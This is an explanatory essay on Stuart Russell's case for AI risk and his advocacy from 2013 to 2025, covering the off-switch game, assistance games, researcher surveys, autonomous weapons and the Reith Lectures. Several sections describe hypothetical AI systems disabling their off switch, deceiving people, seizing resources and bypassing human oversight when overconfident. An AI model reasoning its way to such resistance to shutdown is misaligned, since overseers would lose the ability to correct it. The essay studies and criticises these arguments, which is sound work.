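# Stuart Russell's move from persuading AI researchers to persuading governments, 2021 to 2025

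## Who Stuart Russell is and what he argues

Stuart Russell (born 1962) is a British computer scientist and a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. He studied physics at Oxford and took his doctorate at Stanford, and his research includes machine learning, probabilistic reasoning, planning and computer vision. Many people in the field first know him from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. According to the book's website, cited in Henshall's 2023 profile for *TIME*, 1,547 colleges and universities in 134 countries use it. Since about 2013 Russell has argued that AI researchers are trying to build machines they do not know how to control. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley to work on the problem. He made his case mainly to other researchers at first, and from 2021 increasingly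 to the public and to governments.

Russell's standing made his warning awkward for his colleagues. They could tell a philosopher or an entrepreneur that he did not understand the technology, but many of them had learned it from Russell's textbook. The warning also corrected his own earlier work. As he notes in his slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, the first three editions of the textbook treat a machine's objective as something people give it, while the fourth treats the objective as a hidden quantity. The field did not accept his view at once. A profile in the NZ Herald called him "something of an outlier" and reported his complaint about "denialism" in the industry. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence awarded him a $25,000 prize, partly for "his leadership in creating the field of AI safety", according to AIhub's *Stuart J. Russell wins 2025 AAAI Award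 for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### The standard model and the King Midas problem

Russell starts from the definition of intelligence. In *If We Succeed* (2022), an essay that sets out his whole case, he traces an idea that runs from Aristotle to twentieth-century economics: people act rationally if they can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. Early AI researchers applied this idea to machines, calling a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions could be expected to achieve its objectives, which people would supply. Russell calls this the standard model of AI. A chess program's objective is checkmate, a navigation app's is the shortest route to an address, and a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, maximises a numerical reward. Control theory, statistics and economics rely on much the same approach.

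Russell uses the name "King Midas problem" for the case in which a machine achieves exactly the objective people gave it, but the objective was wrong. Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, got exactly that, and regretted it. In a small example from the textbook, repeated in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. Russell gives a much larger example in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), in which a machine prevents climate change by eliminating the people who cause it. He considers a third example real. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum, he wrote that social media algorithms built to maximise clicks or engagement learn to manipulate their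 users and polarise societies. That is an empirical claim, and it is harder to establish than the vacuum robot's misbehaviour, which follows from the reward alone.

People may manage to write down a machine's objective completely for a simple task, but Russell thinks there is very little chance of doing so once the machine acts in the open world. He also thinks an incomplete objective leads to worse results when the machine is more capable. "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" he wrote on a lecture slide.

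Russell argues that people cannot rely on switching a machine off, because its objective can give it an incentive to stop them. His example is a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. If someone switches it off, the coffee does not arrive, so plans score higher if nobody can reach the switch, and a machine that is good at planning will find such plans. As he puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The machine needs neither a survival instinct nor consciousness for this to happen. The same reasoning gives it grounds to acquire resources or deceive people where that serves its objective. The end point is loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), also for the Senate, compares the human position to that of a chess player facing a more competent program. The argument shows the direction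 of the incentive but little about its size. A robot would leave its switch alone if it could not reach it, or if it would lose more by disabling it than it gained.

### AGI and language models

Russell worries most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he thinks does not yet exist. He also calls it general-purpose AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every relevant dimension. He does not expect it to arrive at a single moment, because abilities differ so much between systems. A search engine, for example, has excellent memory but cannot plan at all. His argument does not require AGI to be close, and Cheng reports in *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* that in February 2025 Russell doubted the common forecast of AGI within a decade. He stresses the financial incentive to build it. In *If We Succeed*, he calculates that if AGI raised living standards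 everywhere to a level that a rich country would consider respectable, the extra income would have a present value of about $13.5 quadrillion. With that much money at stake, he does not expect companies to stop voluntarily.

The argument about fixed objectives applies less directly to large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, because their basic training teaches them to predict text, which amounts to imitating human writers. Russell argues separately that because people write to persuade, to sell, or to win someone's love, a system that imitates their writing well may acquire similar goals, and nobody has a way to find out which ones. His example is the Bing chatbot that spent pages urging the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. One transcript cannot show whether the system had a goal or was continuing a familiar kind of story, and in the testimony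 Russell says only that LLMs "may be forming their own objectives". In a later stage of training, people rank the system's answers and it learns to produce answers that score well. This reintroduces a reward, so the King Midas problem applies directly to that stage.

In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell wrote that over the coming decade the field would probably move away from giant end-to-end networks and return to systems built from parts that engineers understand. ChatGPT appeared later that year, and the industry put its money into larger networks instead.

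### The assistance game

In AI research, alignment means making an AI system's behaviour serve what people want. Russell proposes to achieve this by no longer giving machines a fixed objective. He gives three principles in the slides: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its information about them comes from human behaviour. The machine has to start out uncertain because people cannot write down their objectives completely.

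The mathematical form of this is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their co-authors first called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *AssistanceZero* (2025) points out that Fern and colleagues had already worked on a closely related problem. In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and both receive the person's payoff, but only the person knows what determines it. The machine starts with a probability for each possibility and revises these probabilities as it observes what the person does. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring that person coffee, without coming to want any itself.

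Because the machine learns a person's preferences from their behavior, the person has a reason to teach it. In one of Russell's examples, a person values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51. The person makes two items, and then the machine, which has not been given these values, can make either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If the person makes two staples, the best choice when working alone, they are worth $1.02, but the machine infers a strong preference for staples and makes 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If the person instead makes one of each, giving up two cents, the machine infers that the two are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00.

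### A machine that leaves its switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea to the coffee problem. The machine can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce what it proposes to do and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2, and only the person knows which.

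| The machine's move | If the action is good (0.8) | If the action is bad (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −30 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Waiting is worth 8, because the person lets the good action through and stops the bad one. Waiting beats the next best move by 6, which is the expected harm that the person's veto removes, 0.2 × 30. The machine needs no separate instruction to obey, because the person's decision carries information about the payoff it is trying to maximise, and disabling the switch would lose that information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the machine is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

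The theorem assumes that the person is rational, in the narrow sense that she knows whether the action is good for her and decides accordingly, and that the machine is uncertain whether it is good. If the machine's confidence that the action is good rises from 0.8 to 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.6 and waiting is worth 9.9. The advantage of waiting shrinks from 6 to 0.3, and it disappears at complete confidence. Even at 0.99, a delay that lowered the value of waiting by more than 0.3 would make acting at once the better choice.

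If the person gives the wrong answer at some fixed rate, a machine with confidence of 0.8 still does best to wait unless she is wrong more than about 43 per cent of the time. At a confidence of 0.99, an error rate of 3 per cent is enough to make bypassing her the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a finer model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake, and find the same trade-off. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. But an overconfident machine would treat a competent adult the same way.

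Making the machine as uncertain as possible does not solve this. A machine that is too unsure of what people want cannot identify anything useful to propose, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows as the machine has more actions to choose from. They conceded that in their model the person is the only source of information about the objective. If there were another source, a machine might do better to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey's objection that a machine that starts with the wrong probabilities about a person's values or rationality can remain uncorrectable even within the framework meant to keep it correctable. Garber and colleagues have shown that private information can lead even an aligned machine to resist shutdown, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports.

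*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more philosophical objection, borrowed from Isaiah Berlin. If some human values have no common scale, there is no true payoff function for the machine to be uncertain about, and more observation will not produce one. Russell's own list of open problems includes related difficulties, but not this one. People act against their preferences (a chess player who blunders did not want to lose), their preferences change, a machine might alter them to make them easier to satisfy, and one machine may have to serve many people who disagree. Berlin's objection is a limited problem for the off switch, where a person only has to say yes or no to one proposal. It is much more serious for the larger hope that machines could run much of civilisation on preferences they had inferred.

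The theorem also leaves a practical gap, because it describes how a machine would behave if it already reasoned in this way, but not how to build one. Researchers have since taken assistance games from toy problems to building tasks in the video game Minecraft, but Russell said in the 2024 talk that a replacement for ChatGPT along these lines was "still some distance away".

### Two audiences

AI researchers can remove the fixed objective from search, planning and learning, and rebuild each on uncertainty about what people want. Governments cannot do that work, but they can regulate what companies deploy. Regulation matters because a better design does not protect people if competitors can still sell the old one.

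In *If We Succeed*, Russell argued that researchers first had to agree on designs for provably beneficial AI, meaning systems that come with mathematical guarantees, so that policymakers would have some idea what to require. He was "less sanguine" about enforcement, since a malicious user could remove the safeguards and the world had a poor record against malware. But by December 2023, with researchers still not agreed on such designs, he was telling the Senate that developers should have to show regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them. Makers of aircraft and medicines already have to do this, and a government can require it without knowing how to build safe AI.

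## 2013 to 2020: persuading researchers, and how far it worked

Russell's campaign started from the question "What if we succeed?", which he thought his field had neglected. The first edition of his textbook, in 1995, has a short section on it, but Henshall dates his preoccupation with it to around 2013. Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* (2019) that he first tried out his ideas in public in 2013, on a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He listed five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity, including an asteroid strike and a visit from a superior alien civilisation, and said he would choose the arrival of superintelligent AI.

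### What he asked researchers to do

A year later he put the case in the *Independent* newspaper, with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014) warned that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes did serious research on the risks. Humanity would prepare, they argued, if aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, but it was doing little to prepare for AI.

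The four men asked for very little. They ended the article by urging everyone to think about what they could do now. In an earlier version, quoted in the blog post *We should take Skynet seriously*, they added that this meant "not only scientists, industrialists and generals". In a Cambridge notice, Moss (2014) described the article as a call for more research. The article mentions a treaty against autonomous weapons, which others were already advocating, but proposes no law on AI in general.

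In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit co-founded by Tegmark, published an open letter addressed much more directly to the field. The signatories asked for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, alongside the work on making them capable. Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark wrote the accompanying list of research problems. They grouped the technical problems under verification (did I build the system right?), validity (did I build the right system?), security against tampering, and control (if I built it wrong, can I fix it?). Many of the problems on the list concerned self-driving cars, jobs and legal liability, and would have mattered even if AGI never arrived. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million, and that summer FLI distributed about $7 million among 37 research projects.

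Thousands of people signed the letter, including Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook and later became one of Russell's most persistent opponents. A researcher could agree with all of it without believing that machines might escape human control, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of how many held that belief.

Russell wanted much more. In the announcement of a lecture he gave in Cambridge that year, he argued that "a fundamental reorientation of the field is required" (reproduced in Krakovna, 2015, *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*). In August 2016 he founded CHAI with about $5.5 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He and his colleagues published the assistance game and the off-switch theorem the same year, which gave researchers who accepted his diagnosis a technical programme to join.

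In *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, Russell asked researchers to give up the standard model, a much larger request than adding safety research to their existing work. He liked to point out that civil engineers have no special term for building bridges that stay up. The book also returns to the alien message, and this time humanity sends an automatic out-of-office reply.

The book found many readers outside the field and some determined critics inside it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in the *New York Times* that a machine intelligent enough to outwit humanity would be unlikely to do something as foolish as killing everyone to stop climate change. Russell answers this kind of objection by saying that such a machine may understand what people want and still have no reason to care, because its objective does not include those wants. He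 is right about the standard model, but Mitchell's objection is stronger for systems trained to act on what people mean when they give instructions in ordinary language. In those cases, the risk depends on how reliable the training is.

### The objections

Researchers gave four main reasons for not worrying, and a later survey estimated how many still held them. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with machine learning training, about two thirds of them academics, whether they agreed with common objections he had collected from interviews with researchers. The percentages are rough because about one in ten of those he invited took part, and most of the safety researchers among them came from the fellowship programme in which he did the work.

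Many researchers thought the danger was too remote to worry about. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of the 80 who replied, a quarter said superintelligence would never arrive, and about two thirds said it was more than 25 years away. Etzioni concluded that experts did not see it as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in *MIT Technology Review* that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell wrote in *Human Compatible* that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work.

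Russell's favourite historical reply concerns Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933. Within a day, Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story proves only that experts can be badly wrong about timing, but AI researchers have since made a similar mistake. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to need about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, but it took less than ten. In Field's survey, 42 per cent still agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

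LeCun's main objection was that machines have no drive to survive or dominate because, unlike animals, they did not evolve. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this argument in *Scientific American* in September 2019. Russell replied in a public Facebook discussion by imagining that his coffee robot had a button that disables anyone who might switch the robot off. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, although nobody gave it an instinct to survive.

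LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such an objective without adding safeguards, and that engineers would correct their mistakes as they went along, much as laws correct the behaviour of people and companies. This improved the debate, because both men could now accept the mathematics of the toy example and disagree about whether people can write adequate safeguards before a mistake becomes impossible to correct. Russell doubts it, because legislators have been trying to close tax loopholes for centuries and clever taxpayers still find them. History supports LeCun on machines that engineers can inspect and repair after a failure, but it is weaker evidence about a machine that has a reason to prevent the repair. Field reports that LeCun puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero, while 51 per cent of Field's respondents expected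 drives to self-preservation and control to emerge in sufficiently advanced systems.

Researchers also disagreed about whether people could always switch a machine off. LeCun argued in the Facebook discussion that a robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That holds for an errand, but a machine that manages a power grid or a company never finishes its task. In Field's survey, 35 per cent agreed that people could always just turn off a badly behaved AI. Among those who knew the research on scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but it may also be that people who are already worried are more likely to read it.

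Finally, some people worried about research funding. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, said that doomsday scenarios frighten politicians and the public and so reduce support for AI research. His foundation gave its annual "Luddite" award for 2015 to people who warned of an AI apocalypse. Russell, who debated Atkinson that year, replied that accidents had damaged the nuclear power industry far more than any discussion of risk. The worry about funding proved wrong, since investment in AI grew enormously while the warnings became louder.

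### What researchers thought of his argument

AI Impacts, a small research organisation, surveyed authors from leading machine learning conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and each time asked some of them about Russell's argument. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording, which hardly changed afterwards. Respondents read a passage Russell wrote in 2014, which says the danger is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". His reasons are that a machine's objective is likely to differ from human values, and that the machine has an incentive to keep running and acquire resources.

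The passage also states the King Midas problem mathematically. Russell says that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, a program that runs a factory might control both output and the temperature of the waste water released into a river, with an objective that counts only output. If hotter waste water allows even slightly more output, the program will heat the river as far as the equipment permits.

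AI Impacts then asked, "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" The 2016 answers come from Grace and colleagues, and the later ones from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences and journals sampled | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Researchers contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
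| Replies to the survey | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| No, not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| Yes, moderately important | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| Yes, very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Yes, among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| At least as valuable to work on today as other AI problems | 36% | 60% | 70% |

Each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions, and in 2023 1,322 people answered this one.

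In 2016, 70 per cent of respondents thought the argument identified a problem of at least moderate importance. But 63 per cent thought it less valuable to work on than other problems in AI, so Russell had more trouble convincing his colleagues that the problem was urgent than that it mattered. By 2023 that 63 per cent share had dropped to 30 per cent. Much of the change had happened by the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so excitement over chatbots cannot explain that part. The share who ranked the problem among the most important in the field fell between 2022 and 2023, but AI Impacts had expanded its sample from two publication venues to six, and the new respondents may have had different views.

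Researchers did not become more pessimistic over the same period. In all three waves, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. A separate 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), found a median of 2 per cent, though with reworded questions. The share who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority did rise, from just under half in 2016 to about 70 per cent in 2022 and 2023.

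Several researchers distrust these surveys. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, said he declined to take part in 2023 because many of the questions are written from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and some assume that human-level machines will be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. Critics also pointed to money from Open Philanthropy, which has funded AI Impacts and helped to fund CHAI.

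Some of this criticism does not apply to Russell's question, which does not ask anyone to estimate a probability. But the question presented the case for worrying without any case against it, and offered three kinds of yes and two kinds of no. These faults probably inflate agreement in every wave, but they do not easily explain a rise, because the wording stayed the same. Grace (2025) defends the sample in *FAQ*, saying that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. She adds that people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment as everyone else.

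### Did Russell change their minds?

The rise in agreement is consistent with a successful campaign, but the surveys cannot show that Russell caused it. AI Impacts has no figures from before 2013, and its first wave came after the newspaper article and the research letter, so its baseline already includes any effect they had. Between 2016 and 2022 Russell founded CHAI and published *Human Compatible*, but AI systems also became far more capable over the same period. Other people had made similar arguments, notably the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014). A new generation of researchers also joined the field, which can shift its average opinion without anyone changing their mind. Finally, the survey question names Russell as the source of the argument, and some respondents may have been reluctant to dismiss the concerns of someone whose textbook they had used.

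Field tested persuasion more directly by randomly giving each participant one of four short texts to read and asking about their beliefs before and afterwards. One was Russell's essay on myths and moonshine, the source of the passage in the AI Impacts surveys, and another was a magazine article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Participants rated Russell's essay most favourably, but none of the texts produced a statistically significant change in their beliefs. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. The effect of one short reading is also weak evidence about the effect of years of lecturing, supervising doctoral students and updating a textbook.

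A newer and larger survey suggests less concern about existential risk. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024. They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories. Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) or jobs (7.1 per cent). Another 4.0 per cent concerned alignment and control, which is closer to Russell's subject. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story".

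The two sets of results are compatible. A researcher can think that alignment is a very important problem and still worry more about fraud or propaganda, and a question about the single greatest worry does not show what comes second. O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask about Russell's argument, so their survey cannot extend the AI Impacts series. They also object to AI Impacts treating researchers as forecasters, while Grace puts their response rate at 4 per cent, against the 7.6 per cent they report. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the survey, which gives the higher figure, and the lower figure is based on the 4,260 included in the analysis. Grace also wrote in October 2025 that AI Impacts had run another wave in 2024 and would publish the results soon.

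The profession's institutions also provide some evidence. AAAI (2025), a study by a panel of senior researchers that included Russell, lists ethics and safety among the topics that have become central at all major AI conferences. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77 per cent of the 475 people who answered the panel's survey put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing AGI. That majority takes risk much more seriously than Ng did in his remark about Mars, but their answer does not commit them to Russell's alternative to the standard model.

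### The exception: autonomous weapons

Russell was lobbying governments about lethal autonomous weapons from the beginning. These weapons select and attack targets without a person's decision, and Henshall reports that Russell became a vocal advocate of a ban after an email from Human Rights Watch in 2013. He worries that manufacturers could make them cheaply enough for attackers to use swarms that select victims by skin colour or political affiliation. A rifle needs someone to carry it, so the number of soldiers limits the size of a massacre, but a small group could launch a very large number of drones.

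An autonomous weapon can be dangerous because it does exactly what its owner intends, so the case for banning such weapons does not involve the loss-of-control argument. A government can also forbid them without waiting for researchers to solve alignment. This helps explain why Russell could ask for a ban on autonomous weapons years before he asked governments to restrict AI in general.

In April 2015 Russell spoke to diplomats in Geneva at a meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. That July FLI published another open letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it, including LeCun. In this campaign, he and his allies needed researchers mainly for signatures they could show to governments.

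In November 2017 Russell and FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a short film timed for another meeting in Geneva. In the film, a salesman presents palm-sized drones that recognise a face and fire a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use them to kill politicians and students. Russell appears at the end to say that the film only combines technologies that already exist. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, objected in *IEEE Spectrum* that no government was building such drones for mass killing, and that defences as simple as nets would stop many of them. Russell and three colleagues replied that defenders could not put nets over whole cities and that mass production would make the drones available to many buyers. Scharre's objection was fair if the film is treated as a forecast, but a ban is meant to take effect before such weapons are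 mass-produced.

Diplomats responded much more slowly than the film's audience. States set up a formal group of experts under the convention in 2017, but it works by consensus, so a few opponents can hold up the rest. Russell returned to the subject in one of his 2021 Reith Lectures. In September 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York called on states to begin negotiating a legally binding agreement at the convention's review conference in November.

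## 2021 and 2022: the Reith Lectures and advice on the EU's AI law

In 2021 the BBC invited Russell to give the Reith Lectures, its annual radio series. He was the first computer scientist to give them, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021). Earlier lecturers included the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who gave the first series in 1948, and Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell's co-author on the 2014 newspaper article. Stuart Russell presented his lectures as a way to explain AI rather than to lobby. In UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021), he said that the media discussed AI constantly but offered few chances to explain it in depth, and that everyone had a stake in the questions.

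The BBC recorded the four lectures in front of audiences around Britain and broadcast them in December. The table's list of requests is based mostly on *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, a short summary on a socialist website.

| Lecture | Recorded in | Broadcast | What Russell asked for | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The biggest event in human history | London | 1 December | New rules for corporations | Voters and legislators |
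| The future role of AI in warfare | Manchester | 8 December | A treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | Governments |
| AI in the economy | Edinburgh | 15 December | Redistribution | Governments and voters |
| AI: a future for humans | Newcastle | 22 December | Machines built on his three principles, and codes of conduct | Researchers and companies |

### Social media and the rules for corporations

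In London, Russell discussed the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. He did not consider them "particularly intelligent", but he said they have "more power over people's cognitive intake than any dictator in human history" (Leszkiewicz, 2021, *This year's Reith Lectures ask*, *New Statesman*). The example suited a general audience because it did not depend on superintelligence and most listeners used social media.

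He explained the mechanism more fully in an interview with the World Economic Forum soon afterwards. The algorithm has no concept of a person. It represents each user as a history of perhaps a thousand clicks and refusals, and learns which item to send next to get the most clicks in the long run. Suppose a user clicks on 10 per cent of moderate articles and at first only 5 per cent of extreme ones, but after seeing a hundred extreme articles comes to like them and clicks on 20 per cent. Over a thousand articles, sending only moderate ones produces 100 clicks and sending only extreme ones produces 185. An algorithm that maximised only the chance of the next click would send moderate articles, but one that maximises the total will send extreme ones and so change the user's tastes.

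Whether this happens on real platforms is much less certain. Russell was more cautious in the interview than in the lecture. He conceded that "we actually don't know the answer", because the companies keep the data to themselves, and he called the available evidence suggestive but not conclusive. His claim that the algorithms have learned to manipulate people rested on mathematical models built by his own group. The uncertainty led him to ask that researchers and governments be able to see the data, a modest request that does not depend on the claim being true.

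Russell also made his most political remark in the London lecture. Some people describe corporations as profit-maximising algorithms, and he said it made no sense to blame them for behaving that way, because "we're the ones who wrote the rules". He wanted people to change the rules. On this view, a company is another machine with a badly chosen objective, which company law, taxes and liability can correct. But two years earlier, Russell had used tax loopholes to make the opposite point against LeCun. If clever taxpayers can get around a legislature's rules, companies can too, and new rules would have to be revised repeatedly.

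Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), whose reviewer attended the London recording, praised Russell for being neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic, but doubted that general-purpose AI was a sensible goal. It accepted that people might want machines that design bridges, cook for a hundred guests or teach children to read, but questioned why one machine should do all of these. The review also repeated an objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who finds it implausible that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would give it control of the universe without testing it.

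Russell had an example that partly answers Pinker's objection. In one of the lectures, he imagined asking a machine to reverse ocean acidification, which it does with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Engineers who tested the plan might notice the loss of oxygen and forbid it, but the next plan might poison the fish, and the one after that might kill the seaweed. Testing finds the failures that somebody thought to test for. It is still a strong defence when it can be done on a small scale, such as in a tank of seawater, and Pinker's objection is strongest in those cases.

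### A treaty on weapons

In the Manchester lecture, Russell argued for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, as he had been doing with diplomats since 2015. His main worry was that these weapons would become cheap enough for anyone to buy. He was optimistic about a ban, and cited the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, land mines and blinding lasers. States banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely, and he hoped they would do the same with autonomous weapons. But an autonomous weapon can share its cameras, motors and chips with an ordinary commercial drone, so inspectors would find it harder to tell whether a factory was breaking the rules.

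The most detailed criticism of the lecture is *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, by Keith Scott of De Montfort University. Scott objected that the BBC had advertised a talk on AI in warfare and broadcast a case against one type of weapon. Russell said nothing about supply, Scott wrote, although driverless lorries at a depot are a likelier near-term use of AI than swarms of killer drones. Russell also left out software that helps commanders compare options, and the military's own work on combining human judgement with machines. Scott regarded Russell as a campaigner whom the BBC had presented as a neutral expert.

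Scott timed the recording to show how little the other speakers could say. Russell spoke for 42 minutes and 41 seconds, or 74 per cent of the programme, while ten members of the audience shared about seven minutes. Three of the ten worked in defence: an air commodore at the Ministry of Defence, the head of the AI laboratory at the ministry's research agency, and a director at Fujitsu's defence business. Together they had 4 minutes and 43 seconds, about two thirds of the audience's time. The format favoured Russell, as a lecture does, but the BBC had found informed people to question him.

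Scott called it naïve to stop all research on autonomous weapons, because adversaries would carry on and nobody would learn how to defend against them. This is a good objection to a ban on research, but a weaker one to a ban on the weapons, which is what Russell and his allies had asked for in their 2015 letter. The treaty on biological weapons, for example, forbids states to develop or stockpile them but allows work on vaccines and other protection. Scott also described autonomous weapons as a "currently non-existent threat", although he had earlier repeated Russell's example of a Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya. The harder problem is that adversaries may cheat, so a treaty needs some way to catch them.

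### Jobs and redistribution

Russell's Edinburgh lecture was about employment. John Maynard Keynes wrote about "technological unemployment" in 1930, but many economists later thought they could prove it was impossible. They argued that automation makes goods cheaper and that people spend the savings on other things, which creates other jobs. Russell accepted that this happens but denied that it would continue indefinitely. He illustrated the point with a paintbrush analogy that he also uses in *Human Compatible*.

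Suppose that painting a house with a very narrow brush takes 100 days, and that only ten owners in a town of 1,000 houses will pay for it. The town's painters then have 1,000 days of work. With a better brush, the job takes ten days and 400 owners pay, so there are 4,000 days of work. With a very wide brush, it takes one day and all 1,000 owners pay, but the total falls back to 1,000 days. Any further improvement can only reduce the work, because every owner is already paying.

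The analogy shows how better tools can create jobs in a trade for decades and then destroy them, but it does not show that employment falls everywhere, because the painters may find other work. Russell's argument for that broader claim depended on AGI, which would do the other work too. He asked his interviewers how many people would keep their jobs if everyone on Earth had a twin who was more cheerful, less hungover and willing to work for nothing. He thought none would. An economist could reply that the twins can work only so many hours a day, which leaves some work for people, though perhaps at low wages. That reply fails if companies can copy the twins as cheaply as software, so the dispute is partly about how much computing power AGI would need.

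The *Prospect* reviewer considered it historically illiterate to imagine that AI would simply bring mass unemployment or total leisure, because earlier machines changed what people wanted and where they lived as well as how they worked. That is fair about past machines, but none of them could learn almost any new job as quickly as a person.

Russell told the audience, "I don't know any near-term solution other than redistribution." In the longer run, he hoped people would do work for one another that depends on knowing what it is like to be human. Such work often pays badly now. He compared a babysitter on $5 an hour with an orthopaedic surgeon on $5,000 and attributed the difference to knowledge, because surgeons know how to mend a leg but nobody has a comparable science of bringing up a child well. He therefore wanted governments to reorganise education and research around the human sciences,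 and to start early because it would take a long time. The problem of lost jobs has little to do with loss of control, since a perfectly obedient machine could put just as many people out of work.

### Codes of conduct

In the last lecture, in Newcastle, Russell returned to the question of control and set out the three principles behind the assistance game. He said someone from the EU had once asked him whether Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics could become real law, and he said they could not. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. Russell said in the interview that a self-driving car that obeyed it would never leave the garage, because nobody can guarantee safety on a motorway. He meant his own principles to guide researchers in setting up the mathematical problem that a machine then solves, not to serve as laws for robots to consult.

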